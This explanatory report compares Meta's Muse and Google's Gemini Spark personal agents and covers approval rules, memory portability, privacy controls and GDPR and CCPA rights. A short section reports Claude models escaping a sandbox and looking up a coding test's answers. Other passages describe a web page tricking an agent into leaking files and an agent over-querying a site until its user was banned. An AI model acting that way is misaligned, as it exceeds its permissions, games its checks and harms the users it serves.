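Both Meta and Google sell personal agents that require approval for some types of action. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse, an agent that runs on its own virtual machine, a cloud computer reserved for one user. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user.

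Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* lists more actions that need confirmation. The table compares the two products using the companies' own descriptions, not independent tests.

| | Muse | Gemini Spark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions that need approval | Sensitive ones, such as sending an email or making a purchase | Certain ones, such as sending messages, making purchases, changing the user's data and submitting web forms |
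| Passwords and payment details | Muse can use them without seeing them | The user may have to take over the browser to enter them, but can let Spark use saved logins |
| When the user is away | Muse keeps working and comes back for approval | Scheduled tasks run, and the user may be unable to stop a mistake |
| What the user can check | A record of what Muse has done and plans to do | The plan, the progress and the files used |

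A separate checker helps because a web page that tricks Muse into sending Maya's files to a stranger may not trick Sentinel. But Meta calls Sentinel an agent too, so it may make its own mistakes, and the announcement doesn't report how often Sentinel approves harmful actions or blocks useful ones.

Meta's executives told Axios they were aware of the risk that users would approve requests without thinking. Muse therefore carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised and asks about more sensitive ones. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. This is close to the advance permission that would suit Maya, provided she can set it up without reading pages of options.

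Google is more cautious about its own safeguards, warning on its help page that they don't guarantee protection and that the user's active supervision is the most important defence. Yet Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* promotes the agent as working even while its user is asleep. Google advises people not to schedule tasks they consider sensitive, so they have to judge in advance which tasks those are. Sorting travel confirmations on a schedule might seem harmless, but one of the emails could contain a request to change a booking.

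If a user presses "Stop" in the Chrome side panel, Spark stops browsing there but may carry on with the task in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press the stop button in Spark's text box. Someone who has just noticed a wrong purchase would reasonably expect either button to withdraw permission for the whole task. Turning Spark off pauses its schedules, but turning it on again resumes them automatically.

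A related Google feature operates selected Android apps for the user. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini may ask the user to take over to finalise a transaction, but it could also place an order without confirmation. A list of actions that need approval therefore partly describes what the company intends, and an agent may fail to recognise that an action is on the list.

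Some actions are also hard to approve in advance. Meta says that Muse can negotiate for its user, and Hindustan Times reports that it can phone businesses in the US to get quotes or book a haircut. Maya can approve a call, but not everything the agent will say during it. If a contractor offers a discount for agreeing immediately, the agent needs a rule on whether it can commit her to anything. A safe rule would let it collect offers but require it to ask her before accepting one.

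Permission for one party to act doesn't automatically cover another. Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, describes a test in which human contractors quietly placed some of the calls people made through Muse. Meta had enabled the feature for half of its employees, who had given a task to software but had not agreed to let a call-centre worker hear the details. Some of them warned that sensitive information could leak, and a Meta vice-president acknowledged that the company should have disclosed the test properly beforehand. Meta has withdrawn the feature for now.

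The journalist Shivam notes in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* that it is still hard to decide which actions should require approval. Meta and Google agree on the obvious cases, such as purchases and emails. The harder cases are actions that look minor individually, or that commit the user to something without a payment.

### Agents that exceed their permission and services that refuse them

Permissions are useful only if the agent stays within them or other software stops it from exceeding them. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, to complete a task, and have searched a project's saved history for the answers to a coding test. These examples don't show how often a personal agent would exceed its permissions, but they are a good reason not to rely on the model alone.

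For purchases, a payment system can enforce the limit. Muse already pays with one-time card numbers that hide the user's real card details. If such a card also had a $450 limit, Maya's agent couldn't buy an $800 ticket even if it had misunderstood her or predicted with high confidence that she would approve. Messages are harder to control this way. Software can restrict who receives them, but deciding whether a sentence commits Maya to something takes judgment.

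Maya also can't give an agent permission on behalf of a website. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its site on 20 September 2026, citing its terms of service. Resy, a US restaurant booking platform, doesn't allow unapproved bots or agents. It has locked out users whose agents kept checking for tables, and it banned one venture capitalist after a rival agent called Instinct contacted the site "hundreds of times every hour" for him.

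Checking for an open table spends no money and leaves nothing to undo, so most systems that grant permission by type of action would allow it without asking. But the user lost access because the agent checked too many times. A permission for repeated actions should therefore limit how often the agent can perform them. If a site forbids agents, Maya's agent should tell her before it uses her account there, because she may not want to risk her account for a table, even one she might badly want.

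## Who holds the model and how the user can correct it

Maya's control over her agents also depends on who holds her personal context model, because the holder decides whether she can see, change or move an entry. The holder could be the company behind her AI assistant, an independent intermediary, or Maya herself, on her own device or in a repository she controls.

| Holder | Who can read the model | Who profits | What leaving costs |
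| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI provider | The provider, within its own policies and the law | The provider, through subscriptions, advertising or commissions | Whatever the provider inferred and won't export |
| Intermediary | The agents Maya approves, and the intermediary unless its technology prevents it | The intermediary, through fees | Little, if rivals support the same format |
| Maya | The agents she approves, and the companies that run their models | Mainly Maya, though the agents' makers benefit too | Little for the files, but she has to look after them |

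### When the AI provider holds it

The provider holds ChatGPT's memory, which is a model of the user. Google's Personal Intelligence lets the Gemini assistant draw on a person's mail, photos and searches. Apple's personal context draws on the messages, mail and files on a person's devices, so it falls between the first and last rows of the table.

Providers have an advantage in integration and security. In an essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, the software developer Duncan Davidson describes putting his personal context on his own server. Any agent he chose could access it, but the server was not connected to his contacts, calendar and messages, which an assistant built into Apple's or Google's products can already use. He also had to handle security and backups and keep the server running. Most people would do this worse than a large company's security team, although a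 breach at the company could expose far more people.

The provider also has reasons to keep the model to itself. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a "context flywheel", in which each conversation or uploaded file improves an assistant's results, better results attract more users, and those users supply more data. Users who can't take their data with them have to start again when they switch to another assistant.

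A provider can profit from the model without selling it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* gives the example of an agent that compares prices with a user's preferences and willingness to pay. Maya benefits if the agent uses her $600 limit to rule out more expensive fares. But if the provider earns a commission, it could use the same limit to steer her towards a $590 fare when a $420 one would suit her.

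According to Kochar and colleagues, OpenAI says it does not share ChatGPT conversations or memories with advertisers. That statement does not cover what OpenAI itself uses to select ads. Advertisers can also install a script that sends OpenAI records of page views and purchases on their sites.

### What gets lost in a move

Memory power asymmetry is one name for the imbalance between a person who forgets and a system that doesn't. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving such a system is psychologically as well as practically difficult, especially after years of intimate conversations. This claim is theoretical, but researchers have measured part of the practical difficulty.

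*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested whether one language model can use memories written by another. Two models, Llama and Qwen, answered questions about 48 histories. The table rearranges the results by which model wrote the memory.

| Memory | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Free-form notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
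| Fixed structure, filled in by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed structure, filled in by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Unprocessed history | 71.2% | about 91% |

Qwen lost 13 percentage points when it switched from its own notes to Llama's, while Llama gained 10 by switching to Qwen's. Both did better with Qwen's notes, so the main problem seems to be bad notes rather than a mismatch between writer and reader. The fixed structure transferred almost perfectly, though it may have suited the test questions unusually well.

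So if Maya exported her entries as plain sentences, a new assistant could probably use them, but it would lack whatever the old one had left out. Companies also have more reason to help people switch to their products than away from them. *MemShift* (2026), for example, cites a Google help page on importing from other AI platforms into Gemini.

### When an intermediary holds it

An intermediary could store Maya's entries and supply them to agents from any company. If it didn't sell an assistant or travel bookings, it would have less reason to bias her agents' recommendations. But it would still need income, and a subscription would be safer for her than commissions from the services that read her entries.

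Technology could keep the intermediary from reading the user's entries. *MemTrust* (2026) proposes running the store in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the server's operator can't read. Before sending any data, the user's software would check a fingerprint of the server's code against a public record. The user could also move to another provider without either company seeing the unencrypted entries. This protection ends when an agent receives an entry, because the agent's language model has to read it.

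*Towards a Platform for Mastering Personal Sovereignty* (2026) calls for several independent providers with common standards, so that nobody depends on one company. When a user withdraws permission, the system should pass the withdrawal on to everyone who received access. The proposal also gives each person a unique, lasting identifier that links their data across services. The user would control this identifier, but companies that received it could use it to match their records about her.

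### When the user holds it

Before he tried a server, Davidson kept his context in a folder of text files on his laptop. He could read and move the files easily, but he couldn't conveniently reach them from his phone, and agents running elsewhere couldn't reach them at all. He now favours keeping personal context in the ecosystem a person already uses, which for him is Apple's. His early prototype synchronises the repository through iCloud and gives selected entries to outside agents through MCP.

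Davidson's solution would let him control the model without hosting it himself. Apple would run the storage, but he could inspect the entries, decide who may read or change them, and export everything as plain text. The export is important because without it, he would replace dependence on an AI company with dependence on a phone company.

The operating system could also manage the sharing. *AOHP* (2026) describes an open-source system in which apps share preferences through the operating system instead of through each other's databases. An agent could then use the delivery time a user prefers in one shop to help compare products in another, and the user could later revoke access.

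An AI company can still read the entries when the user holds them. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that people who combine their data themselves usually send it to a cloud model. A single AI company could then see more of a person's data than any shop or social network ever had. The paper calls this reliance transitional, because people can switch providers or run open models on their own machines. For now, a local model may be a worse orchestrator, so Maya might have to choose between better privacy and better results.

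### The argument for a user-owned layer

The position paper on the Human Context Protocol (HCP), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the user should own the model wherever it is stored. The paper notes that providers now infer people's preferences from their behaviour and give them little control over the result. Language models make another approach possible because they can act on preferences stated in ordinary language. A store of such preferences could work with any assistant, and the user could limit or withdraw each assistant's access.

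*Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, an earlier version by Shah, South and colleagues, adds an economic argument. If people can take their preferences with them, they can switch AI companies more easily, so the companies have to compete for them. A small company with a good travel agent could serve Maya well on the first day, without years of data about her.

The argument is convincing about competition, but it depends heavily on people stating their preferences, which they often struggle to do. The store would therefore also have to include inferences, and somebody would have to check them.

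Companies also need a reason to take part. A new company gains from reading a shared store, but one with years of its own data loses an advantage by contributing. *Position* considers market incentives among the counterarguments. A policy article from O'Reilly proposes legal rules, modelled on open banking, that would require large platforms to give authorised developers access to users' data, subject to security standards and limits on its use.

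Whether a memory is nominally "user-owned" may matter less than whether the user can move it to another assistant. *Beyond Provenance* (Lin, 2026) models memory as produced jointly by a user and a platform. Suppose a better memory is worth an extra $100. Maya and the platform would each have the full incentive to improve it only if each received the whole $100, but there is only $100 to share. Lin proves that no balanced assignment of ownership can solve this problem, and concludes that rules on portability would do more than rules on nominal ownership. The result comes from a formal model rather than market data, but the conclusion is sensible, because Maya would gain little from owning entries that no other assistant can read.

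### A record the user has accepted

Davidson proposes something narrower, a repository of what the user wrote, the facts and preferences they chose to keep, and observations that agents proposed and the user accepted. Each item would keep its source and history. An agent could still draw its own conclusions about the user, but those would stay with the agent.

By default, agents could only propose changes to the model, although a trusted agent could earn permission to edit it directly. Permissions would depend on the connection as well as the subject, so an agent connected through a work account would see nothing about the user's family. Davidson wants to be able to see his whole life in one view, but he doesn't want any agent to have that view.

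This is easier than transferring everything companies know, because no company has to hand over its internal model. It would keep a false entry out of the shared record if the user noticed the mistake, as the approval step in memorywire would. However, Davidson would let a policy approve some entries automatically.

The proposal's weakness is that it leaves out agents' private inferences about the user. If Maya's travel agent privately concludes that she would pay $800, it could show her expensive fares even though her accepted record lists $600. She couldn't correct that conclusion because she would never see it. Davidson compares an agent's private model to the picture that any acquaintance has of him, but acquaintances don't usually choose which prices he sees. His proposal is a good basis for what agents share, but users still need some way to inspect private inferences that affect a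 purchase.

### Why pods struggled, and what could happen if they succeed

Solid's data pods gave people similar control years ago. Stanford HAI attributes their poor adoption to the difficulty of self-hosting, the lack of a mature ecosystem and limited support for setting permissions in ordinary language. Language models could help with permissions. They could also make it easier to add information, because a person can tell an assistant something once instead of filling in a database. Companies would still need a reason to support the store.

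Portable storage has worked for mail and calendars. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that programs for both once commonly used shared protocols, such as IMAP and CalDAV, to reach data stored elsewhere. People could use these programs without caring about data ownership because they worked with their existing mailbox. A personal context model would probably need to be that easy to use.

If a standard profile succeeded, it would create a different danger. Today, a hotel would have to ask Maya a long list of questions to learn about her health, budget and habits, and many guests would refuse to answer. With the profile, the hotel could request everything at once and offer a discount to anyone who agreed. If most hotels did this, she could refuse only by paying more or staying elsewhere.

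Pods already have features that could encourage this. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) criticises them for being designed mainly to help enterprises handle customer data and for making data accessible by default. It also cites their support for cases where the user must grant access for compliance reasons. A safer design would give the hotel only the entries needed for the booking. It would also send the same reply whether Maya had withheld an entry or never had one, so that the hotel couldn't penalise her for refusing.

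### How people react to inferences about them

Users' own priorities are a useful test of these proposals. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) adapted GUM to work on exported ChatGPT histories and showed 18 people what it inferred about them. Each person selected six inferences that stood out, and the software added up to six that it had scored as highly sensitive. Participants rated the resulting 215 inferences from 1 to 5.

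Participants were more curious than upset. They gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 and rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They reacted worst to the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.7.

Some inferences were uncomfortable because they were wrong. In one case, the software treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the participant applying for the job. Others were accurate but unwelcome, including one about legal records and gender identity. Of the uncomfortable inferences, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate. A correction button would help only with the inaccurate ones.

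Comfort also depended on who would use an inference and for what.

| Recipient and use | Average comfort (out of 5) |
| --- | --- |
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to take actions for the user | 2.34 |

The last row is a warning for anyone who wants specialist agents from several companies to share one model. However, some participants found the idea of such tools too abstract, and 137 of the 215 inferences got the same rating in the last two rows. People might be more comfortable with a travel agent they had chosen. The survey also changed the recipient and the use together, so the ratings can't show whether people minded the recipient or the use.

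Participants wanted to correct mistakes, restrict who could use accurate inferences, and let temporary facts expire. Some wanted to approve any transfer to another company. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing the conversation behind each inference, because participants used this evidence to decide whether to correct or restrict the inference. The sample was small and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' software rather than from ChatGPT's own memory. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of control people want than of how many people want each one.

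### The controls that companies document

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies. They found 788 settings and actions, and used them to refine a five-category taxonomy. The table gives examples from each category, followed by others outside the taxonomy. The totals vary because not every control applies to every product.

| Category | Example | Products that document it |
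| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence: whether AI may be in the user's environment | Turn an AI feature off | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Collection: what it may gather | Don't keep what the user submits | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Use and sharing | Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| | Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 (62%) |
| | Choose which connected services receive data | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| | Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 (20%) |
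| Persistence: whether an agent may stay after its task | Revoke its access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Autonomy: what it may decide alone | Require approval for actions | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Outside the taxonomy | Delete data | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| | Export data | 5 of 30 (17%) |

The gap between deletion and export suggests that it is much easier for users to leave a product than to take their data with them. But the count of five products with export may be too low, because the researchers were looking for controls that stop or limit something, and an export tool does neither. For the same reason, the audit doesn't count products that let people view or correct individual entries, or see which agents have read them. The 27 products with deletion may not all let users delete a single inferred entry, since deleting a chat could count.

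Monteiro's participants also wanted data to expire. Of the 30 products, 16 have a setting for how long to keep data, but it may be controlled by an administrator or developer rather than the person the data describes.

The audit records what companies document, not whether the controls work. The researchers viewed the products from the United States, so they may have missed settings available in Europe. They also couldn't see everything behind a login or an enterprise contract. Their sample favoured the largest technology companies and the most valuable AI companies, which may document more controls than smaller ones.

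### Correcting an entry after agents have copied it

Even a control that works perfectly in the personal context model may not affect the copies in briefs, summaries and other agents' memories.

| Control | Effect in the personal context model | Effect on copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See | Maya can check the current entries | None, and other agents' memories stay hidden |
| Edit | Later queries return the new version | Old briefs and summaries keep the old one |
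| Delete | Later queries don't return the entry | None, unless each holder deletes its copy |
| Switch off | Agents stop reading or adding entries, depending on the product | None |
| Export | Maya gets a copy she can move | One more copy exists |
| Review the access log | Maya can see which agents read an entry | She learns who first received it, but not whom they told |

Suppose Maya lowers her travel budget from $600 to $500 while her travel agent is searching. The agent's brief still contains the old limit. If the brief included the budget entry's identifier and version number, ordinary software could check for changes before any purchase. A summary such as "Maya usually spends about $600" is harder to fix because it may no longer be linked to the original entry.

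A deleted entry can also return if the evidence for it remains. If Maya deletes "interested in timeshares" but keeps the email it came from, the system may infer the same thing again. Recording that she rejected the entry would prevent this. But if she deletes her diagnosis, an instruction never to infer epilepsy would preserve the fact she wanted removed. A system should therefore offer "this is wrong" and "forget this" as separate choices. For the second, it may have to remove the source or exclude it from future processing.

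A switch labelled "memory" could also mean several things. A prototype by Kochar and colleagues lets the user discard each session, keep an archive without using it in later sessions, or keep transcripts without turning them into a model of the user. With only one switch, someone who wanted each session discarded could easily have the transcripts kept instead.

Providers also keep some copies for a time. Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. Google stores prompts and outputs from the Gemini API, which outside developers use, for 55 days to detect abuse. If Maya's travel agent uses that API, a brief containing her budget could stay with Google after the trip, even if she deleted the entry from her own repository.

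An access log is the best starting point for finding copies. The design from Stanford HAI includes a log that nobody can rewrite. If that log recorded that an agent read "has epilepsy", it would still reveal the diagnosis after Maya had deleted it, so the log should identify entries by number instead of repeating their contents. The log also would not record any copy that the travel agent gave to a hotel agent. Stanford HAI lists, as a question for further work, how a withdrawal of consent should spread across connected tools.

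Specialists could discard their briefs when a task ends and query the model again next time, so the user would have no old copies to correct. The closest control in the audit, clearing an agent's working state, appeared in only 11 of 28 products. Maya could check that the files were gone from her own computer, but she would have to trust the company to delete them from an agent in the cloud.

### Rights under EU and California law

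The law gives people some control that a product may not offer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that handle personal data about people in the EU, with some exceptions. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to larger businesses and protects California residents.

| Right | GDPR | CCPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | A copy of the data, and information about its sources and recipients | The specific information a business has collected, and the kinds of parties it disclosed it to |
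| Correction | Inaccurate data | Inaccurate data |
| Erasure | Data the company no longer needs, or has no other legal basis for keeping after the user withdraws consent, among other cases | Data the business collected from the person, with exceptions |
| Portability | Data the person provided, in a machine-readable format, if the company processes it by consent or contract | A copy in a portable format, where technically feasible |

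These rights only partly cover inferred entries. Under the GDPR, an inference about Maya is personal data, so she can ask to see it and correct it. But under European regulators' guidance, portability covers what people provide and what a service observes, not what a company infers from it. Maya could take her booking history to another assistant but might have no right to take "prefers morning flights".

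California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to know covers inferences a business generates itself. The right to deletion is narrower, because it applies to information collected from the consumer. A Californian might therefore be able to see an inference but have a weaker claim to its deletion.

Both laws partly cover copies. Under the GDPR, a company that corrects or erases data must tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that people can generally ask who the actual recipients are, which could help Maya trace an entry even without an access log. In California, a business must pass a deletion request to its service providers and to companies it sold the data to or shared it with for targeted advertising. A hotel that received Maya's details because she asked for a booking usually wouldn't be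 one of those companies, so she would have to contact it herself.

EU law also offers some protection against services that demand a whole profile. Consent must be freely given, and it may not count as such if a company makes a service conditional on data it doesn't need. A hotel could ask for Maya's arrival time but would struggle to justify requiring her savings goals. It would be much easier to design the profile so that it never sends hotels her savings goals than to enforce the rule against every hotel.

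*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) notes that few people or companies use direct transfers between platforms, even though the GDPR established portability as a right in 2016 and California introduced similar rights in 2018. Stanford HAI finds that the technology needed to make these rights meaningful doesn't exist at scale.

If Maya keeps her own repository, she can open and edit it without relying on a legal right. She still needs legal rights of access and correction against the companies whose agents have read it, and she may have to make a separate request to each one.
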